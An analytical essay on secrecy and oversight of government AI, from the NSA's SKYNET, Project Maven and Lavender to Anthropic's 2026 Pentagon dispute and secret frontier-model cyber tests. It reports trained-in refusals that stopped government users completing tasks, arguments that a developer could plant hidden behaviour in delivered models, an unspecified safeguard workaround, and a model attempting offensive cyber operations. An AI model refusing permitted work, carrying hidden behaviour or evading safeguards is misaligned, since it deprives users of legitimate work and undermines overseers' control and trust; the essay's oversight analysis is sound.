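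A similar doubt applies to the 21 phones under surveillance. When the analysts trained the model on only the original seven pairs, the top 500 contained five such phones. The number rose to 21 after they added phones from NSA reports to the training data. People who appear in those reports are more likely to be under surveillance already. Unless the analysts removed the added phones before counting, some of the improvement came from counting phones the model had been trained on.

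Ars Technica had gone further and suggested that SKYNET might have caused the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Nothing in the slides shows that SKYNET chose targets. Its analysts called the results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. In the second presentation, the courier model is one input among several, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports. Killing every suspected courier would also have made little sense, since a living one could lead the CIA to his employer.

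Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that software alone picked anyone to kill, and more likely that analysts and commanders combined its results with other intelligence. Without records of individual strikes, outsiders cannot tell how much weight they gave to a high score. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Until 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any legal duty to presume that a person was a civilian in cases of doubt. The Pentagon then revised it to tell commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

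The NSA's own analysts knew the model's main limits, since they had written on a slide that it achieved low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half" of the couriers. Three years later, outsiders multiplied the false alarm rate by 55 million, examined the test more closely, and objected that journalists fit the profile. Any competent statistician inside the agency could have done the first two, and perhaps one did. No released document shows what happened to SKYNET after June 2012, so outsiders cannot tell whether earlier criticism would have changed anything.

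### Project Maven

The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017. It used computer vision to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, which the military was recording faster than analysts could watch it. Google's part in the project, however, was not widely known until March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it after Google employees had discussed it on an internal mailing list.

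More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter to Google's chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* says that some resigned. Google said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. In June 2018 it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

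The employees objected to the purpose of the work and did not claim to have found a technical fault. The Pentagon lost a supplier because of their protest, but Maven continued with others, including the data analysis company Palantir. Similarly, after Congress banned Total Information Awareness, its tools moved to a different agency.

Figures on how well Maven worked came much later, and from its users. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. These figures are easier to interpret than SKYNET's because a person can usually check afterwards whether an object was a tank. An enemy who knew that Maven performed poorly in snow could exploit that, which is one possible reason to publish less. But American soldiers also needed to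 know about the weakness, and a supplier that hoped to sell more software had little reason to publicize it.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man.

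According to the report, the army approved this use after checking several hundred marked people by hand and finding that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The sample came only from people the system had marked, so if the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had no meaningful connection to either group. It is less certain that the checkers were measuring the right thing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants. Lavender could therefore have matched its trainers' labels accurately and still repeated their mistakes.

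The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people soldiers could attack. The army said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

A week later The Guardian published a recording of an Israeli intelligence colonel speaking at a 2023 conference at Tel Aviv University. He explained how his unit had used machine learning during fighting in 2021 to find unknown members of a group from known ones, much as the NSA had tried to do with couriers. He also said that people made the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the recording makes the army's broad denial hard to accept. The public has only conflicting accounts from the officers and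 the army of how carefully officers checked the results, which is the more important question.

The SKYNET slides contain some numbers that outsiders can debate, whereas the evidence about Lavender consists almost entirely of testimony. Nobody outside the Israeli military can repeat the 90 percent check. In both cases, the phrase "human in the loop" is vague, because it can describe an analyst who spends a day testing a match against other intelligence or an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming the target's sex. The NSA's presentation uses the phrase without indicating how long the human had.

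### The exemption for national security

The public learned about SKYNET, Google's role in Maven, and Lavender from leaks and employees. No AI law required their disclosure, and the main laws written since would not have done so either. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not cover systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature that September, excludes national defense, and governments that join it need not apply it to activities protecting their national security, although they are still expected to respect international law. In the United States, the White House budget office's AI rules for federal agencies exclude national security systems.

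Governments have a reasonable argument for keeping the details of these systems secret, since a courier who read SKYNET's list of warning signs could stop changing SIM cards. But the exemptions also remove duties that would reveal much less, such as testing a system before use or recording that it exists.

In October 2024, President Joe Biden filled part of the gap with internal rules, issuing National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for agencies to follow. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Agencies also had to list their high-impact systems every year, as Patel explains, but the memorandum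 did not require them to publish the lists. Their AI oversight staff had to write annual reports, with public versions "to the greatest extent practicable".

These rules would probably have required the NSA to formally assess and test a tool like SKYNET before relying on it, but outsiders would not have learned from them that the tool existed. The agencies also judged their own compliance, an arrangement that had worked badly with the alert list.

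President Donald Trump revoked the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, and told them to keep it as consistent with the civilian rules as they considered appropriate. He also ordered a classified annex. The new memorandum requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that its use respect the Constitution and the law. It does not list prohibited uses or require officials to compile inventories. The 2024 rules are therefore no longer in force, though officials could restore some of them in the new policy.

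EPIC objected that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights, and that it refers to the privacy of American "citizens" when the law also protects many noncitizens. Neither group would include the people in Pakistan whose phones SKYNET scored. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was more favorable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and welcomed its plans for standard tests and a dedicated test range. But he warned that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law. The ease with which one president replaced another's rules supports his case for legislation.

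Breaking Defense described the revoked rules as guardrails that the administration considered too restrictive. Trump also responded to a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic by using the memorandum to tell agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### The double black box

These internal rules may not be enough. Ashley Deeks argues that government secrecy now surrounds software that is itself opaque, which she calls a double black box. Overseers of secret programs already struggled to find out whether officials had acted lawfully and sensibly, who was responsible when they had not, and how they justified their decisions. Deeks argues that AI makes all three harder. A legislator who learns that a weapon hit the wrong target may not learn whether software chose it, how much freedom the software had, or why it failed. When an algorithm makes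 a serious error, responsibility could lie with the programmer, the contractor, the analyst or the commander, and each can blame the others.

The cases here support Deeks's argument about secrecy more strongly than the argument about opaque software. Ball and other critics found the problems with SKYNET from 20 slides, without examining its decision trees. They needed the error rates, the number of examples and a description of the test. Outsiders can check a model they do not understand by comparing its answers with the correct answers, as Maven's users did with tanks.

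Intelligence agencies often lack correctly labeled data. Kniep points out that there are countless pictures labeled as cats but very few phones labeled as belonging to terrorist couriers. She adds that compartmentalization makes the shortage worse, because staff cannot freely label data or share it with each other. If so, secrecy can make a model less accurate as well as harder to review. Reviewers with clearances would face the same shortage. They would also be less likely to notice, by inspecting a large neural network's calculations, that it had learned the wrong thing, because those calculations are much harder to follow than a decision tree's.

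Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the one for covert action. It would ban AI from nuclear command and control, restrict some uses, and require the executive branch to report others. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an executive branch review process like the one Obama set up for targeted killings.

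Patel accepts the diagnosis and supports more reporting, but doubts that these models fit. Officials can notify Congress of a covert operation because it is a distinct event. A system that helps commanders choose targets may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations, so Congress would first have to decide which of them count. In the case of SKYNET, it is unclear whether officials should have reported the experiment, the scan of 55 million phones, or only a decision that relied on a score.

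The two also disagree about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Deeks expects its judges to ask about a model's training data and error rates when the government relies on AI to seek permission for surveillance. Patel is not sure they would, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply this information. The court's record supports Patel's doubt, because its judges long accepted the NSA's description of the alert list. Patel also proposes that the court review AI used in the Section 702 program, under which the government targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024 without individual court orders.

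One of Patel's more modest proposals was to publish unclassified summaries of the inventories that the 2024 memorandum required. Less than a year later, Trump revoked the memorandum, which ended the duty to compile the inventories. Congress could still require both the inventories and the summaries. Patel also wanted an independent board with security clearances, like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board but with a larger mission and budget. The existing board's reviews of the phone-records programs support this idea, although they came after years of collection.

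Deeks hopes that technology companies can also restrain agencies, because the government needs their products. Patel thinks this is unlikely, since the companies have been promoting AI as necessary for national security and warning against regulation. Google's withdrawal from Maven is the best evidence for Deeks's view, but Google's managers had wanted the contract until their employees found out about it. In February 2025 the company removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons.

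## Commercial AI models on classified networks, 2025 and 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in 2024. Unlike SKYNET, Claude has a public version, which customers, competitors and researchers use every day and complain about when it fails. How much this reveals about the copy on a classified network depends on what the company and the government changed, and on who can observe the model there.

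### What the developer can still observe

A language model is essentially a huge file of numbers and the software that runs it. A cloud company or defense contractor puts one on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet, by installing a copy on servers there. The best public description of what happens next comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He had an interest in showing that the company had little control, but the government did not rebut his account.

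The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used dedicated models called Claude Gov, which have much weaker safeguards. These record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the models. It can forbid a use by contract, but it would learn of a violation only if somebody told it.

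Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after installation. If it discovers a flaw, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The time this takes on a classified network is not public.

The safety tests that Anthropic publishes for its commercial models are therefore an uncertain guide to Claude Gov. Results on factual errors probably carry over fairly well if the two versions share most of their training, which seems likely, but results on refusals do not. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial model refused some of its prompts, which Lin attributed to the agency's lack of a specially tailored Claude Gov model. The Pentagon runs its own evaluations, separate from the secret tests under Executive Order 14409. Its testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks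 and compare the answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, and the results are not public.

Anthropic learns of failures only through its customers. Ramasamy declared that, apart from the contract dispute, government customers had given "only ever" positive feedback about Claude's performance. Anthropic has said that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Two years of such work without complaints could mean that Claude performed very well, or that complaints did not reach the company.

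The Iran war produced a more serious example. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets. The episode shows that a developer may be unable to investigate whether its model contributed to a disaster, though none of this shows that Claude was involved in that strike.

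### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). In July the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Anthropic already held a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, granted after 18 months of vetting. Its policy for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

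That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract.

Amodei's objections were partly technical. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, he wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He thought surveillance with Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible. The Pentagon could have tested the first objection, which is a developer's warning about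 a failure mode. The second also involves the question of who should decide what surveillance is acceptable, and Anthropic has no special authority on that.

Another dispute began after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it. A developer that cannot observe its model has to ask how customers are using it, but the Pentagon treated this question as evidence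 of a threat.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4 Michael, whose memo had called the company "hostile", emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing that "we are very close here."

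### Is a vendor's influence a security risk?

At first the government argued that Anthropic might interfere during a battle. Frenkel (2026) reported on a filing in which its lawyers warned that the company could disable or alter its technology in wartime. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The government then gave up this argument, telling the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". (DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

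Its second argument was better. The Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic, which trains them, could build in a restriction or something worse before handing them over. Ordinary testing might not reveal the behavior if it appeared only in rare circumstances. An old precedent is the trap door that Honeywell unknowingly shipped with Multics. Checking a large neural network for hidden behavior is much harder than checking an operating system.

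But this argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the government did not trust it. Its evidence for this distrust was the company's refusal to change the contract, its public statements and the question about the military operation. On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. One of the two laws covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this meant covert acts, not an open disagreement over terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden changes.

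A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied the other law, which is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The majority did not think the company's motives mattered. It also did not consider the lack of a kill switch decisive, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

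The majority was right that a developer keeps some control through new versions. Its evidence about refusals is weaker, at least for classified work. The refusals Lin describes at the CDC involved the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve them. Katsas had raised a wider concern at the hearing in May, saying "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Unpredictability is a reason to test any model thoroughly, and possibly to keep it away from weapons, which was half of Anthropic's position.

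Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on more practical grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for labeling the company a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent from the appeals ruling. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

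The appeals ruling could also affect safety. Restrictions trained into a model are among the few protections that still work on a classified network, because they do not require monitoring by the developer. If the government can treat these restrictions as a supply-chain risk, suppliers have a reason to remove them and to avoid asking awkward questions. Anthropic restrained the Pentagon for about two years, as Deeks had hoped technology companies could, until the Pentagon decided it could do without Claude.

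The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But in practice the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

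### The move to other suppliers

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10 and expected to finish by the end of the month. Project Maven's software had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying it was a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (Democracy Defenders Fund, 2026) names OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle among the companies with agreements to put AI on classified networks.

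Using several models also lets analysts give the same question to two of them and investigate when the answers differ, a safety benefit that Michael did not mention. This helps less if the models make the same errors, as the Eastport panel's independent battle groups might have done. Only people with access to the network can make the comparison.

Little public evidence shows how well the replacements work. Michael, the official who led the break with Anthropic, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Unlike Bloomberg's 2024 figures on Maven, his account does not include an error rate.

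Vincent also interviewed officials about the government-tuned models recently added to GenAI.mil. One said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. How the companies adapted them for the military is mostly secret, although one thing the Pentagon wanted has come out in a lawsuit.

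### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept sued under FOIA for the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

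OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause came from a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Yet The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were labeled as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then said to disregard the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Intercept is not neutral, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published the documents. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted it, and the Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the final text.

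The request may have been reasonable, because a commercial model may refuse to discuss explosives or nerve agents with an analyst whose job is to study them. But a refusal rate counts good and bad refusals alike, so a model that agreed to everything would score perfectly. To judge such a clause, a reviewer would need to know which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept and how the modified model behaved in tests, and neither is public.

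The other records show that, beyond selling software, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and could receive test data and briefings on military operations in return. They also agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that she wanted independent assessments instead. The companies know their models best, so their forecasts are useful, but the Pentagon would need someone else to check them.

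OpenAI's contract for classified networks, dated February 27, allows the company to place its engineers with military commands. These engineers might observe far more of the model's use than Anthropic could, although what they may report to their employer is not public. The government completely redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section. It also redacted descriptions of items added to the companies' contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The documents from Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may have one.

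OpenAI says its signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot check how the contract defines those terms, because the company has released only excerpts.

### How the public found out

| What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Claude Gov existed | Anthropic's announcement |
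| Four companies had Pentagon contracts in 2025 | Official announcements with few details |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two limits | Unnamed sources in the press, then public statements and emails filed in court |
| Anthropic could not read prompts or risk scores | Anthropic's lawsuit |
| Central Command used Claude in the Iran war | The Wall Street Journal's reporting |
| The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" | The Intercept's FOIA lawsuit |
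| Most classified work had moved to other suppliers | Michael's remarks to reporters |

The public learned from routine announcements that the programs existed and who supplied them. Nearly everything it learned about who could monitor the models, and on what terms, came from a commercial dispute or a lawsuit. Anthropic described its lack of access in a filing because it had to show that it could not sabotage Claude. If the contract Michael thought was "very close" on March 4 had gone through, the company would probably never have filed that description. Google and xAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon, so outsiders know much less about their arrangements, which could be better or worse.

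The litigation also showed that some of this secrecy was unnecessary. The government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the unclassified declarations explained who could read prompts and who tested new models. An agency could publish the same information about every supplier without revealing any prompts or targets.

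It has no general duty to do so. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), observed that contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI, rather than laws or regulations. Citizens may have to sue to see a contract, unlike a regulation, and then receive it with the important section blacked out. Other requesters have had less success than The Intercept. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes whole pages of redactions in records about a generative AI test that cost more than $100,000. In September 2026 the news organization The War Horse sued for records of how senior Pentagon officials use AI, after receiving none of the records it had requested in July.

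## Secret government tests of frontier AI models, 2026

Claude Gov and its replacements are special versions that run where outsiders cannot observe them. In June 2026 the Trump administration also began setting up secret tests of ordinary commercial models before their release. Outsiders can examine these models more easily than they could SKYNET or the NSA's alert list, because they can run their own tests once a model is on sale. But they do not know what standard the government uses to judge a model dangerous, or how each model scored.

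### The order of June 2

Frontier models had become good at finding security flaws in software, which can help a hospital fix them or a criminal exploit them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave officials 60 days to do two things.

The White House told the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and a typical cyber task is to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National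 Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, being dangerously good at designing pathogens would not make a model covered.

Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It is unclear who decides what is appropriate. The sentence about the NSA director begins "Such a determination" and directly follows the words about sharing, so that phrase could refer to either decision.

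The second job was to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These partners get early access so that they can find and fix flaws in important systems. The order puts the 30 days before the partners' access and doesn't limit how long that access lasts, although some press accounts describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it because he worried about stifling innovation.

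Section 3 ends with a clause that bars reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and another provision preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined "covered" too narrowly, or the review was too short. The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies had the staff to do the work, since CISA had lost a third of its employees and the Treasury knew mainly about threats to banks. It also asked what would happen if the testers and the developer still disagreed after 30 days. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway, but it would have to consider how the government might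 respond.

### CAISI stops publishing

Until then, the main federal tester of frontier models had been CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department that published some of its findings. It issued evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit and that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

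Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and praised its expertise, but he thought that public findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

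The halt required no change in the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements giving the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had never provided for public transparency about the tests.

The halt was also incomplete. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted this finding in an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna also cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out how far the models repeated Chinese government propaganda. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study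 this and publish the results "as appropriate". Measuring propaganda does not involve jailbreaks or software flaws, so the usual security reasons for secrecy apply only weakly to that omission.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department's export control office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, says that the company had ninety minutes to act and that the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

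The public could not examine the evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Another company had apparently alerted the officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. The decision cannot have been based on the classified benchmark, because officials had had only ten days to start building it.

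Access to Mythos 5 was restored first, for a limited group of trusted partners whom the government has not named. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

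Officials had a good reason to keep the workaround secret while it still worked, since anyone with access to Fable 5 could have tried it. That does not explain why they also withheld the order, its legal basis, and even a rough estimate of how much the workaround would have helped an attacker who already had other models. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the government prevented serious attacks or took two products off the market over a minor fault. The settlement does not answer that question, because Anthropic had strong reason to offer better safeguards in either case.

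Unlike the public, the company had to repair the weakness. Seitz's task force had set the condition that a weakness could be hidden only if secrecy did not get in the way of its repair. If Anthropic's account is right, the government did not at first meet that condition.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had already been reviewing models for weeks when they finished the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. Google said in July that it had given officials a cyber model before releasing it. On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, without naming any company that had joined.

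On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The official still would not describe its contents, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

Officials went over the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some people in the industry thought they had received little guidance (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. The framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though officials were considering whether to include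 them. The exemption is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model afterwards.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7. Ten days later the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The nonprofit sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and told the court it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which the AI commentator Gary Marcus thought revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

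On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The National Cyber Director's office sent a letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted. They list 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Stated grounds |
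|---|---:|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, privileged or deliberative material |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged or deliberative material |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same information law, confidential business information |

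The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, and in August an official had called the framework unclassified. It could have been classified later, because President Obama's order on classification lets an agency classify a document after somebody has requested it, provided that a senior official takes personal responsibility. The official in August may also have spoken imprecisely. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, but none of the three classification levels uses that wording, so it is unclear which level the officials had in mind. If they showed the same text to company representatives without clearances on August 4, a judge might ask why publishing it would be so harmful.

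The claim that the framework is deliberative also looks doubtful. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request and told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this were "textbook public records". Courts have generally refused to let agencies withhold adopted policies as deliberative. But a judge who rejected that claim could still accept the national security claim, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

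The government has a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names. It says the names came from confidential customer lists, which companies have a commercial reason to protect. It could still publish the criteria for choosing partners. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors do, and outsiders cannot check whether officials chose it for the importance of its systems or for its political connections. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework that set the rules for approval.

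### Reasons to hide the test

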